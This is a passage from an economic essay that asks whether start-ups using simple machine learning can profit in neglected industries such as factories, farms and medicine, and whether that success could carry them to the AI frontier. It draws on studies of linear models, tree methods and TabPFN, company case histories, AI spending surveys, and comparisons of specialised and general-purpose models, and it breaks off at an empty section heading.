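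An earlier essay, O'Reilly's *Untapped opportunities in AI*, gives three more specific conditions under which large internet companies are unlikely to dominate: the data are scarce and hard to add to, the data can't be interpreted without a sophisticated model, or law and contracts prevent anyone from pooling the data across customers. Sensor data from factories meet the last two. The second condition doesn't help a newcomer with simple methods, though, because it describes problems that simple methods can't solve.

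The investor David Beyer had more faith in simple methods. In *The dirty secret of machine learning* (Webb, 2017), he says that "so many problems could be solved by just applying simple regression analysis", yet few industries do even that. The LessWrong participant whose small-data tricks didn't interest the big companies may have found one of these gaps. But engineers also reject tricks that don't work, so their lack of interest is weak evidence of an opportunity.

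### Why crude formulas predict well

Psychologists were comparing simple formulas with experts long before modern machine learning. In 1979 Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies in which both predicted a number, such as a graduate student's average grade, from the same figures. Linear regression beat the experts' intuition. More surprisingly, so did formulas that gave every figure the same weight and had not been fitted to any data.

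One of these formulas subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex, and predicts that they are happy if the result is positive. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports that in one data set this was right for all 12 unhappy couples and 28 of the 30 happy ones. That is 40 of 42 couples, compared with 30 if every couple had been predicted to be happy. The sample is tiny, though later small studies found similar results.

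Equal weights work because predictors tend to overlap. Suppose a factory scores each machine's risk of breaking down from d readings, all on the same scale, and any two readings have a correlation of r. If the best weights are positive and add up to 1, the correlation between the best score and the equal-weight score is

√[(r + (1 − r)/d) / (r + (1 − r)Σw²)]

where Σw² is the sum of the squared best weights. Take three readings (age, vibration and temperature) with r = 0.5 and best weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The formula gives √(0.667/0.73), or 0.96, so the two scores put the machines in nearly the same order. With unrelated readings the correlation would be 0.85. The shortcut fails if a reading that should lower the score gets a positive weight, so someone still has to know which way each reading points.

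*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) extended the argument to more complex methods. It compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s, with the best published result on each of ten randomly chosen data sets. The table gives error rates for five of the ten. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement linear discriminant analysis achieved over always guessing the most common class.

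| Data set | Guessing | Linear method | Best method | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% |
| Vehicle types | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% |
| Parts of images | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% |
| Breast cancer | 34.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 96% |
| Heart disease | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% |

The linear method achieved at least 85% of the improvement on all ten. But the last column can overstate the method's value to a customer. On the image data, it made nearly six times as many errors as the best method. At those error rates, a factory sorting a million parts a year would make 83,000 mistakes with the linear method and 14,000 with the best one. If each mistake cost $10, the better method would save the factory $690,000 a year.

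Hand's answer is that small differences often disappear in use, because a model is later used on cases that differ from those it was trained on, as when a factory changes its supplier or a bank starts lending to younger people. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that older methods often have similar error rates but denied that this means there has been no important progress, since the easy gains come first. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, added evidence for simple rules but also gave an exception to Hand's argument, which is that researchers can sometimes show that one method is better without knowing how common each class will be or how serious each kind of error will be.

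### Decision trees against neural networks

Most business records are tables, with a row for each customer or machine and a column for each fact about it. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) tested whether neural networks, the layered models used in deep learning, had overtaken boosted trees on such data. They used 45 data sets, with at most 10,000 training rows each, and tried about 400 settings for every method on each data set. The search took 20,000 hours of computing.

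The trees outperformed the neural networks however many settings the researchers tried, and were generally faster. To find out why, the researchers smoothed out sudden jumps in the training data. This hurt the trees much more than the neural networks, which suggests that the networks had already been missing those jumps. A cow's milk yield, for instance, might hold steady up to a certain temperature and then drop sharply, and a tree can represent this with a single yes-or-no test. Useless columns, which business tables often contain, also hurt the neural networks more than the trees.

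The study doesn't show how often a linear model would have been enough, because Grinsztajn and colleagues removed data sets on which one did nearly as well as the stronger methods. They also removed missing values, which a vendor can't do so easily with a farm's records. Still, in 2022 a small company with free software and an ordinary computer could match or beat the methods that technology giants favoured, at least on medium-sized tables.

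### A pretrained model for tables

That changed in January 2025, when *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller et al., 2025) introduced TabPFN, a transformer trained on about 100 million artificial tables. A user gives it a new table with some answers missing, and it fills them in without further training. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest older methods that had been tuned for four hours.

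On a scale that sets the best method on each data set to 1 and the worst to 0, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost, the best tree method with default settings, averaged 0.752. This scale makes the gap look larger than it is. If the methods' accuracies range from 90% to 91%, a difference of half a percentage point counts as 0.5.

Tests on medical records found much smaller differences. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared a later version of TabPFN with 12 established methods on 12 tasks. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it. TabPFN beat the best established method on two tasks and lost on ten, but most gaps were no larger than 0.02. It also typically took 5.5 times as long to run. The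 comparison is a little unfair to TabPFN, because Shaktah and colleagues picked the best of the 12 rivals for each task after seeing the results. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) also found fairly even results on eight clinical data sets, with boosted trees clearly ahead only on two large collections of intensive-care records.

The broadest test so far is *Beyond IID* (2026), which covers 142 data sets. Pretrained table models were clearly better than trees and ordinary neural networks on 50% of them and equally good on another 20%. They did worse on tables with more than 100,000 rows and when they predicted for a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Several of the researchers develop pretrained table models themselves, which makes the unfavourable results more believable.

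The weakness with new groups matters a lot to an entrant, because a start-up that learns from 20 factories and sells to a 21st needs its model to work on a new group. In September 2026 Prior Labs, the German company behind TabPFN, released a stronger version, described in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Its best variant beat the strongest conventional method in 96% of tests on a standard benchmark. Carefully tuned neural networks still did better on new groups, later time periods and large tables, though TabPFN matched the best methods on new groups and later time periods when the tables had no more than 100,000 rows.

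TabPFN may be the clearest recent case of outsiders beating established methods cheaply. Training the 2025 model took eight consumer graphics cards two weeks, or 2,688 card-hours, which would cost about $1,300 at 50 cents an hour. But large companies soon entered the niche. Google released a rival, TabFM, in June 2026, and *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) announced that customers of Google's BigQuery database would be able to use it with one short command. The business software company SAP completed its purchase of Prior Labs in July and is investing more than €1 billion in it over four years, according to *SAP's EUR 1bn bet on AI is about tables, not chatbots* (Stan, 2026).

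These models also make skill with algorithms less valuable to an entrant. Tuning boosted trees well takes experience, which a start-up could sell, but now a customer can get good predictions from a small table in seconds. *In-hospital testing of NIVPredict* describes a hospital tool, built on the freely available TabPFN, that predicts how patients with acute respiratory failure will do on a breathing mask.

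### Why an industry stays neglected

If the methods are free and work well, something else must be stopping these industries from using them. Often the obstacle is that they have no table of data to analyse. A factory may keep its quality reports on paper or as scans of handwritten forms, while each machine stores its readings where other systems can't reach them. Beyer expected the state of an industry's data to predict how quickly it would adopt machine learning.

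Getting permission to use the data can be harder than making the sale. Chip makers worry about industrial espionage and may keep whole plants off the internet. Departments don't always want to share records with each other, let alone with a supplier, and employees may suspect that the software will expose their mistakes or replace them. Someone then has to clean the data. Two identical columns may be duplicates, or they may come from two sensors that happened to agree that day. Only a person who knows the machine can tell. Palantir, a data company, built much of its business by sending large teams to customers' sites to do this work.

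Customers also have different needs. A search engine can offer the same product to everyone, but a dairy and a steel mill need different predictions, and two steel mills may have different furnaces. Ng has described this as a major obstacle in manufacturing, where thousands of small problems each need their own model.

Sales are slow too. A farmer may want to check a yield forecast against three harvests before buying, which takes three years. In medicine, a company may need a regulator's approval before it can sell a diagnostic tool. American lenders have to tell applicants why they were rejected, which discourages lenders from using models they can't explain. A correct prediction also earns nothing if nobody acts on it, for example because the maintenance manager doesn't trust statistics.

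Some of these industries may be neglected by mistake. Technology companies hire few people who have worked in a dairy, so they may not know what a dairy would pay for. An entrant that knows could make money there at today's costs. Other industries are neglected because serving them costs more than they would pay, so finding such a gap doesn't in itself give an entrant a way to make money. A market can also be worthwhile for a company of 50 people but too small for Google. That leaves room for a start-up, but it limits how large the start-up can become there.

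### A worked example

Suppose an industry has 2,000 plants, and predicting breakdowns would save each of them $50,000 a year. A vendor charges a third of the saving, or $16,667 per plant, so its revenue if it wins every plant is

2,000 × $16,667 = $33.3 million a year

The vendor also pays to connect its software to each plant's machines and records. The time it takes to earn this back is the integration cost divided by the yearly fee. The table leaves out salaries, support and interest, all of which would make the results worse.

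| | $200,000 per plant | $20,000 per plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of connecting every plant | $400 million | $40 million |
| Time to recover the cost | 12 years | 1.2 years |
| Ten years of fees minus integration | −$67 million | $293 million |

The algorithm and the savings are the same in both columns, but an integration cost of $200,000 per plant gives vendors good reason to neglect the industry, while a cost of $20,000 makes it an attractive business. A vendor that wants to win such an industry should therefore usually work on reducing integration costs before improving its predictions. If a better model raised each plant's savings by 10%, the vendor would still need almost 11 years to recover $200,000.

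Who pays for integration also matters. If it costs $200,000, the plant and the vendor together would recover the cost in four years, which many companies would accept. But the plant keeps only two-thirds of the savings, so it would need six years if it paid alone, and the vendor, which gets the rest, would need 12. The project may therefore never happen, even though it would benefit them both. Coding agents could help by writing the software that connects the systems, but they can't make a plant manager hand over the data, and every competitor can use them too.

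One industry of this size, like the dairy farms considered earlier, can't pay for a frontier model. The $33.3 million is 1.7% of the $2 billion annual training cost in that example, so a company would need to win 60 such industries and spend all its revenue on training. Matching what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 would take about 150 industries. In the cheaper case, ten years of fees minus integration costs would cover roughly one final training run at 2026 prices.

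### Four companies that tried

Blue River Technology is probably the best success story. Two Stanford graduates founded it in 2011 and first built a machine that thinned lettuce, using cameras to identify which seedlings to remove. They then built a sprayer that recognises weeds and applies herbicide only where it finds them. The tractor maker John Deere bought the company for $305 million in 2017. Deere says farmers used the resulting system on more than a million acres in 2024 and cut their use of certain herbicides by 59% on average.

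Blue River succeeded in an industry that the technology giants had mostly ignored, and its founders and investors made money. But it relied on deep learning, so its success isn't evidence that very simple methods work. It also had to build machinery that worked in dusty fields, and it reached most of its farmers through the company that already sold them tractors.

Ng's Landing AI has had a less clear result. It started in 2017 by helping manufacturers, including the electronics maker Foxconn, and raised $57 million in 2021. Its main product let a factory train a model to spot defects from photographs. In a talk that year, Ng described a system that found flaws in steel sheets with 76.2% accuracy. Work on the algorithm didn't raise that figure, but correcting inconsistent labels and other problems in the data raised it to 93.1%. Ng was promoting this approach, but his example fits the other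 evidence that the algorithm is often not what holds a factory back.

Landing AI later put much of its effort into software that extracts information from documents, which it can sell to banks and insurers as well as to factories. This is a sensible way to avoid needing a new model for every production line, but it also puts the company in direct competition with general-purpose models. Landing AI is private, so outsiders can't tell how profitable its manufacturing business was.

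IBM's Watson Health shows that money doesn't solve the problem. IBM set up the division in 2015, after its Watson system beat human champions on the quiz show Jeopardy!, and spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a project to have Watson recommend cancer treatments, then shelved it. The hospital had changed its patient-record system during the project, and the pilot didn't work with the new one. Doctors also had reason to doubt Watson's advice, since some of its training in cancer care used invented patients instead of real ones. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell most of Watson Health's data and products, reportedly for a little over $1 billion.

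The property website Zillow had plenty of data and years of experience in predicting house prices. In 2018 it began buying homes to resell quickly, using its own estimates to help set its offers. It shut the business in November 2021, after writing down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter, and cut about 25% of its staff. Prices had become harder to predict during the pandemic, and Zillow had been buying faster to meet its targets.

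A company can lose money this way even if its model is right on average. Suppose every home is worth $300,000, and the company uses the model to offer $315,000 to half of the owners and $285,000 to the rest. If owners know what their homes are worth, only those with the high offers will sell. The model's average error is zero, but the company overpays by $15,000 on every home it buys. Advising people on prices is much safer than trading on the predictions, because a bad estimate costs an adviser far less.

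We can't infer much about the usual success rate from famous cases like these four, and two of the companies weren't small entrants. But in each case, good predictions were only a small part of what the company needed.

### Who pays for AI in 2026

Estimates of how many businesses use AI differ widely. In a representative US Census Bureau survey for the period ending May 3, 2026, 19.8% of businesses had used AI in the two weeks before they answered. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, found that 55.9% of its customers paid for an AI product in September. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the two figures measure different groups and behaviour, so both can be right.

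AI adoption varies widely between industries. In early 2024, about 18% of businesses in the information industry used AI, compared with 1.4% in construction, according to Census Bureau economists. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so those levels aren't comparable with the 2026 figure. More recent data from Ramp show a similar order. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) ranks information first, with finance close behind, followed by manufacturing, retail, health care, construction, and hotels and restaurants. Manufacturing, one of Ng's three neglected industries, ranks ahead of several others. The ranking doesn't include farming.

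Spending is far more concentrated than adoption. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) finds that 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80% of the sample's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. On average, a business in this group pays the two companies almost 400 times as much as one outside it. Most of the group are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and heavy spending has barely spread beyond those industries.

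| Businesses in Ramp's data, October 2026 | AI spending per employee per month |
|---|---|
| Top 1% (median) | $10,200 |
| Top 10% | $801 |
| Median business | $16.32 |

A plant with 100 employees that spent as much on AI per employee as the median business would spend about $19,600 a year. The vendor in the worked example charges $16,667 for predicting breakdowns alone. It could still make the sale, because it promises savings of three times its fee, but it would have to persuade the plant to nearly double its AI spending.

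These figures support the claim that the leaders earn most of their business revenue from a few kinds of customer, but they are weaker evidence that other industries use little AI. Ramp's data cover only its own customers, who chose a modern payment service and may be unusually keen on new technology. The data leave out free tools, purchases made outside Ramp, and AI features inside other software. They would also leave out most simple machine learning, since a factory that runs free boosted-tree software on its own computer pays no AI company. Some industries that look neglected in Ramp's data may already be using the methods an entrant hopes to sell them.

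The split of AI spending among departments can also change quickly. Customer service and support grew from 0.8% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in June to 13.3% in October, though engineering teams still accounted for 72%. Kharazian thinks customer-service chatbots may explain the increase, and expects cheaper models to suit this work well. Nearly every industry has support teams, so a neglected industry can start using general-purpose models in customer support before anyone has connected its machines.

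## How sector incumbents and general-purpose models respond

A vendor that makes money by predicting equipment breakdowns in factories shows other companies that the market is worth entering. Firms that already sell machines and software to those factories can add predictions to their own products. Developers of general-purpose AI models are a threat even if they never target factories, because their models may eventually improve enough for plants to use them to predict breakdowns.

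### Who profits from an invention that is easy to copy

The British company EMI brought the first CT scanner to American hospitals in 1973, and the engineer behind it later won a Nobel Prize. But EMI had little experience selling and servicing hospital equipment in the United States. General Electric, which had plenty, built its own scanner, and EMI left the business eight years after entering it.

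The economist David Teece used this case in 1986 to explain why inventors often earn less than their imitators. If patents or secrecy make an invention hard to copy, the inventor has time to build or rent the complementary assets it lacks. If copying is easy, most of the profit goes to whoever already owns those assets. A start-up can easily rent delivery vans, but only two or three companies may have technicians who regularly visit every dairy in a region.

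Simple machine learning is very easy to copy. Suppose software that spots sick cows early is worth $1,000 a year to a farm. A maker of milking machines already visits 10,000 farms, so supplying the software costs it only $100 per farm each year. A start-up has to pay for its own visits, so it spends $700 per farm each year. If the manufacturer spends $3 million to copy the software and charges all 10,000 farms $600 a year, it earns $5 million a year. The start-up would lose $100 a year on every farm at that price.

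The start-up could sell itself to the manufacturer instead. But the manufacturer has little reason to pay much more than the $3 million a copy would cost, plus the profit it would miss while building one. John Deere paid far more than $3 million for Blue River, which suggests it didn't expect to copy the weed-spotting sprayer quickly or cheaply.

### Who gained from the earlier wave of machine learning

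In *AI*, an essay written shortly before GPT-4 came out, the investor Elad Gil estimated how start-ups and incumbents had divided the value of earlier technologies. He put the start-ups' share at perhaps 60–70% for the early internet and 20% for mobile. He thought nearly all the value of machine learning before the current language models had gone to incumbents such as Google, Facebook, Netflix and Amazon.

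These are one investor's rough guesses, and they depend on who counts as an incumbent. Gil's list includes TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which could just as well count as a start-up that won, since it started in 2012 and grew by using machine learning to recommend news and videos. Most of the other winners were technology companies improving products they already sold, so the list fits Teece's argument but contains little evidence about farms or factories.

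Gil suggests several reasons why start-ups did badly. Machine learning often made a product somewhat better, but a newcomer may need one that is ten times better to overcome an incumbent's advantage in customers and money. An incumbent could also "just add AI" to a product people already bought. Some markets were hard for any company to sell to, even with a good product. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built Mycin, a program that identified infections better than the university's own specialists, but hospitals never adopted it.

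The economist Tania Babina and three co-authors published more systematic evidence in 2024. They used employees' CVs to estimate how much listed American companies invested in AI staff from 2010 to 2018. Companies that invested more grew faster, mainly by creating new products, and the gains went mostly to companies that were already large. Growth may itself lead companies to hire AI staff, but the economists found similar results when they used only the differences in hiring that came from companies' ties to universities with many AI graduates. The results suggest that size made AI more profitable, but they can't show that incumbents beat private start-ups, because the sample leaves those out.

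### BloombergGPT

A sector incumbent's data might also protect it from general-purpose models. Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news to banks and investors, was better placed than most companies to test this. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company built a model with 50 billion parameters. Bloomberg assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text from 2007 to 2022, including company filings, news and web pages, and added 345 billion of general text. Training took 512 Nvidia chips about 53 days. The engineers stopped after 569 billion tokens because the model had stopped improving at predicting text it hadn't seen. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the training cost at $2.67 million.

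Bloomberg's engineers compared BloombergGPT with three open models, one of them more than three times as large, and it came first on four of five public financial tests. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before Bloomberg published these results. A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the same tasks for *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). The table gives scores out of 100.

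| Task | BloombergGPT | Best of the three open models | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether news is good or bad for investors | 51 | 50 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the tone towards one company | 75 | 53 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 79 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering questions about earnings reports | 43 | 36 | 76 | 61 |

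GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, including by 33 points on the earnings-report task, which requires arithmetic. Li and colleagues think GPT-4's greater size may be the reason. The two teams didn't always test on the same examples, so small differences mean little, but most of these differences are large. Bloomberg's forty years of collecting financial documents couldn't make up for OpenAI's much bigger training run, whose cost OpenAI could spread over customers in every industry.

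The last column is more encouraging for an entrant with simple methods. The small models averaged 82 across the five tasks, against 79 for GPT-4. The best system for finding names used a conditional random field, a statistical method from 2001. But each small model does only one job, and it needs labelled examples that closely resemble the documents it will process. The same name-finding method's score fell from 83 to 17 when it was trained on general text.

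The contest probably did Bloomberg little harm, because its customers pay for the data, and Bloomberg can run another company's model on that data. A start-up whose only product was BloombergGPT would have been in serious trouble.

### Adapting a free model instead

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, took a cheaper route three years later. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of at most three dozen people further trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 for law, tax and journalism. The final training run cost less than $450,000. The whole project cost about $40 million, including staff, experts and failed experiments, though the company can reuse much of that work.

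| Average score (%) | Qwen3.5 (starting point) | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |
| All tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

The extra training raised Thomson's score in law by five points, to the level of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored almost the same in law without help from Thomson Reuters. A company that had waited for GLM-5.2 would have got most of the improvement without paying for the extra training. Thomson Reuters can still repeat its training on a newer model, and owning the result gives it control over prices, updates and confidential data.

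The $40 million matters more to an entrant than the $450,000. It is more than the factory vendor in the earlier example would take in each year, even if that vendor sold to every plant in its industry.

### How long a specialised model stays ahead

Harvey, a start-up that sells AI to law firms, reported in 2024 that its own models completed 74% of an expert lawyer's work on a test it had designed. General models scored about 60% at the time. According to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), they later reached 90%. If specialisation adds s points and general models gain r points a month, the specialised model stays ahead for

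s/r months

General models gained those 30 points in about a year and a half, or 1.7 points a month. At that pace, they would close Harvey's 14-point lead in around eight months. Less than a year after the first results, Harvey found that seven models running inside its software beat its original system.

Harvey responded by letting customers choose Claude and Gemini as well as OpenAI's models. It has since raised money at an $11 billion valuation. It lost its lead in legal reasoning but kept its relationships with law firms and its software for working with their documents, which seem to have been worth more than that lead.

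Specialised products can also add something the model alone lacks, such as a curated database. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three legal products and ChatGPT on 200 American legal research questions. Both kinds of product averaged 80% for accuracy, but the legal products scored six points higher for citing valid and relevant sources. They searched curated legal databases, while ChatGPT searched the open web. The test used the July 2025 versions of the products. Vendors could withdraw before publication, so the results may overstate how well specialised products perform.

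General models have become much better at law since then, but a lawyer often needs every part of an answer to be right. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the best accuracy on one set of legal reasoning questions rose from 64% in early 2023 to 89% in October 2026. On a stricter test, which gives credit only if a model meets every requirement of a task, the best result was 55%. A model that meets each requirement 95% of the time would complete only about 60% of tasks with ten independent requirements. An entrant can sell checking to catch the remaining errors, at least until general models need less of it.

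### Two opposite results in medicine

OpenEvidence, a search tool that doctors use to look up treatments, may be the best current example of a specialised product beating frontier models. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 American physicians to compare pairs of AI answers to 620 questions that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence. The physicians didn't know which system had written each answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's answers won 25 percentage points more often than they lost. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 did much worse, perhaps partly because its answers were usually shorter.

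The same month, researchers at NYU Langone published the opposite result. They found that slightly older versions of GPT and Claude, and the same version of Gemini, beat OpenEvidence and its rival UpToDate. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), OpenEvidence then demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. The researchers stood by their work and said they had made the required disclosures.

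OpenEvidence was not neutral in the first study either. It supplied the questions, emailed 12,000 physicians and paid the roughly 1% who took part. When Feng and colleagues used questions from a public benchmark instead, OpenEvidence's advantage in accuracy fell to 14 points.

The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU team took its real clinical questions from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. Each kind of product therefore did best on the questions doctors had chosen to ask it. One physician told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If other doctors do the same, both studies could be right.

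Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence later became the first company to score 100% on MedQA, a set of exam-style questions. The score is impressive, but exam questions leave out much of what doctors want from such a tool.

Tests of medical models also give conflicting results on whether specialising helps, largely because they make different comparisons. *Medmarks* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from and found that the medical versions usually did better. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared medical models with the best general models available, and the general ones did better. *LexRubric* (2026) found much the same in Chinese law, where most of the legal models were older than their general competitors. Specialising usually improves a model, but often by less than switching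 to a newer general model would.

Cost can still favour the specialised model. Google's MedGemma, a small open model for medicine, beat much larger general models on some medical images. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma's smallest version needed 500 times less computing than the most expensive model tested. Newcomers in medicine therefore face a cheap specialised model from one of the AI leaders.

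### When the supplier is also a competitor

Companies that build on somebody else's model also face the problem that the supplier can sell directly to their customers. Suppose a coding tool charges $100 a month per user and pays $70 to a model developer. Running the model costs the developer $35, so it earns $35 per user. If the developer launches its own tool at $70, it still earns $35 per user, but the independent company has to match that price and earns nothing.

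The independent company can still make a profit if its tool is better or it finds a cheaper model. If an open-weight model can handle half the work at a fifth of the price, the company's costs fall from $70 to $42, and it earns $28 at the new price. The developer also risks losing a large customer if it competes too hard.

Access to the model can be as much of a problem as its price. In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding tool Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic didn't want to supply a rival. Windsurf's larger competitor Cursor released its own model that October.

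Independent coding companies have kept growing since, but the model developers have grown much faster. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a yearly study of what businesses spend on AI, estimates that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex grew from about $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) puts the rest of the market at $10.1 billion, 2.9 times the previous year's figure. These figures imply that the independents' share fell from nearly 80% to 30% while their revenue almost tripled. Founders and investors could be very happy with that result, but it is much less encouraging for anyone hoping these companies will overtake their suppliers.

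### Where newcomers and incumbents lead

Menlo also estimates that "AI-native" companies, meaning those built around AI, have 96% of the coding market. It estimates that incumbents have 91% of AI spending in IT, 88% in data science and 68% in human resources, and that all three shares have grown since last year.

Start-ups are doing less well than the 96% suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI together have about 70% of the coding market, so the 96% must include them, and all the other AI-native companies combined have only about a quarter of the market. The year before, Menlo Ventures had estimated that start-ups earned 63% of the revenue from AI applications, up from 36%. That rise shows that newcomers can gain quickly on software incumbents, but it doesn't show that small newcomers can hold off the AI developers.

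Complementary assets may explain the differences. Program code sits in ordinary files that any tool can read, and tests quickly show whether new code works. Staff records usually sit inside an incumbent's software, which controls who may see or change them, so an entrant in human resources often has to ask its main competitor for access.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic and several AI start-ups, so it has reasons to describe them favourably. According to Rojas, it surveyed almost 400 American business decision-makers and combined their answers with its own market analysis. It estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to models and OpenAI 31%. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a survey of 100 executives at large companies by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), puts OpenAI first. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI.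 The two surveys use different samples and measures, but each ranks first a company that its publisher has invested in. Nobody without such a stake seems to publish comparable figures for start-ups and incumbents by category.

### The fall in software shares

At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released add-ons that adapted its Claude Cowork assistant to particular jobs, including legal and financial work. Within days, shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, each fell more than 10% in a single day. Shares in other software companies also fell, and traders called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service, the industry's usual subscription model.

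Investors may have expected only slightly slower growth or seen a small chance of disaster, so a fall of this size doesn't mean they expected these companies to fail. A common formula values a share at D/(r − g), where D is next year's dividend, r is the return investors require and g is the dividend's long-term growth rate. If r is 9% and g is 5%, the share is worth 25 times the dividend. Cutting g to 4.3% lowers the value by about 15%.

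Some professional investors disagreed with the market. PitchBook's *SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaS* (2026) called the fear about the industry's business model "a false narrative", but admitted that frontier models had reached expert level in law, finance and health care much faster than its analysts had expected. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 Enterprise SaaS VC Trends* (2026) also found that venture investment in business software rose from the previous quarter, even excluding the huge sums raised by OpenAI and xAI.

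Menlo Ventures argues that AI is expanding the software market, because new budgets paid for 55% of this year's increase of more than $140 billion in AI spending. But the other 45%, over $60 billion, must have come from existing budgets for software or staff, so some suppliers probably lost business.

These releases also show which industries the developers enter first. a16z's *Where Enterprises Are Actually Adopting AI* names technology, law and health care as the sectors most eager to adopt AI. A dairy start-up may have years before Anthropic makes a product for dairies, though its customers can already ask Claude their questions.

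### What protects an entrant

Data protect an entrant if the task depends on facts that a general model can't find. OpenEvidence licenses material from the New England Journal of Medicine, the JAMA journals and Cochrane, according to *OpenEvidence*, a review of the product. But a publisher that licenses its articles to one company can usually license them to another.

Connections to a customer's machines and records also take time to copy. The $200,000 cost made the factory market unattractive in the earlier example, but it would protect a vendor that had already paid it, because a rival would have to spend the same amount. Coding agents are making this work cheaper, so the protection may not last. It is also weak against the company that made the machines, which may not need a new connection.

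Regulatory approval may be a longer-lasting advantage. A regulator approves a particular product for a particular use, so a general model doesn't gain permission to diagnose patients just by becoming good at it. Its developer could apply for approval, but would need clinical evidence and might have to apply again when it changed the model. Established makers of medical devices know this process better than most start-ups.

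A vendor can also accept liability for mistakes. If one customer in a hundred loses $50,000 each year because of bad advice, the vendor has to add about $500 to each customer's yearly fee. A cautious customer may pay this rather than use a cheaper chatbot and bear any loss itself. But the promise is only worth something if the vendor can afford to keep it, which again favours large companies.

Physical equipment is a newcomer's clearest protection against general-purpose models, which cannot spray a field on their own. It offers less protection against a sector incumbent like John Deere, which already had factories and dealers when it bought Blue River.

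Being able to switch models protects an entrant from its supplier, but not from competitors who can switch just as easily. Most of the other protections are complementary assets in Teece's sense, and sector incumbents usually have more of them. A dairy software entrant that is safe from OpenAI may therefore still lose to a milking machine manufacturer. An entrant's best chance is in a sector where incumbents are slow to respond, or where it can build up these assets before incumbents notice the market.

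## Whether success in one sector leads to the frontier

The last step in the entrant's argument is that if it wins and keeps its sector, the revenue, data and skill it gains there will let it build a better general model than OpenAI's. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Nvidia and SpaceXAI each rose from outside the leading group to a strong position in AI, but they support this argument only if they got what they needed from their first markets rather than from somewhere else.

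### What has to carry over

A frontier developer needs money, computing power, skilled people and data. Success in one sector helps a company meet one of these needs only if the company gains the resource there, can use it to build general models, and gets enough of it. A dairy company's records are not useful for building general models, because data on ten million milk yields does not help a model learn contract law. Money is useful anywhere, but a small sector rarely generates enough.

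The company's revenue also has to catch up with frontier training budgets, which keep growing. The formula for how long an indirect entrant takes to catch up in quality applies here too, with revenue in place of the entrant's product quality and frontier training budgets in place of the leader's. The vendor that predicts factory breakdowns could earn at most $33.3 million a year, a sixtieth of a $2 billion training budget. If frontier spending doubled every year and the vendor's revenue tripled, the vendor would catch up in ln(60)/ln(3/2) years, or about ten. Both figures would then be around $2.2 trillion, far more than a company could earn by predicting breakdowns. An entrant therefore needs an enormous market or outside funding.

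### Anthropic reached the frontier before it won coding

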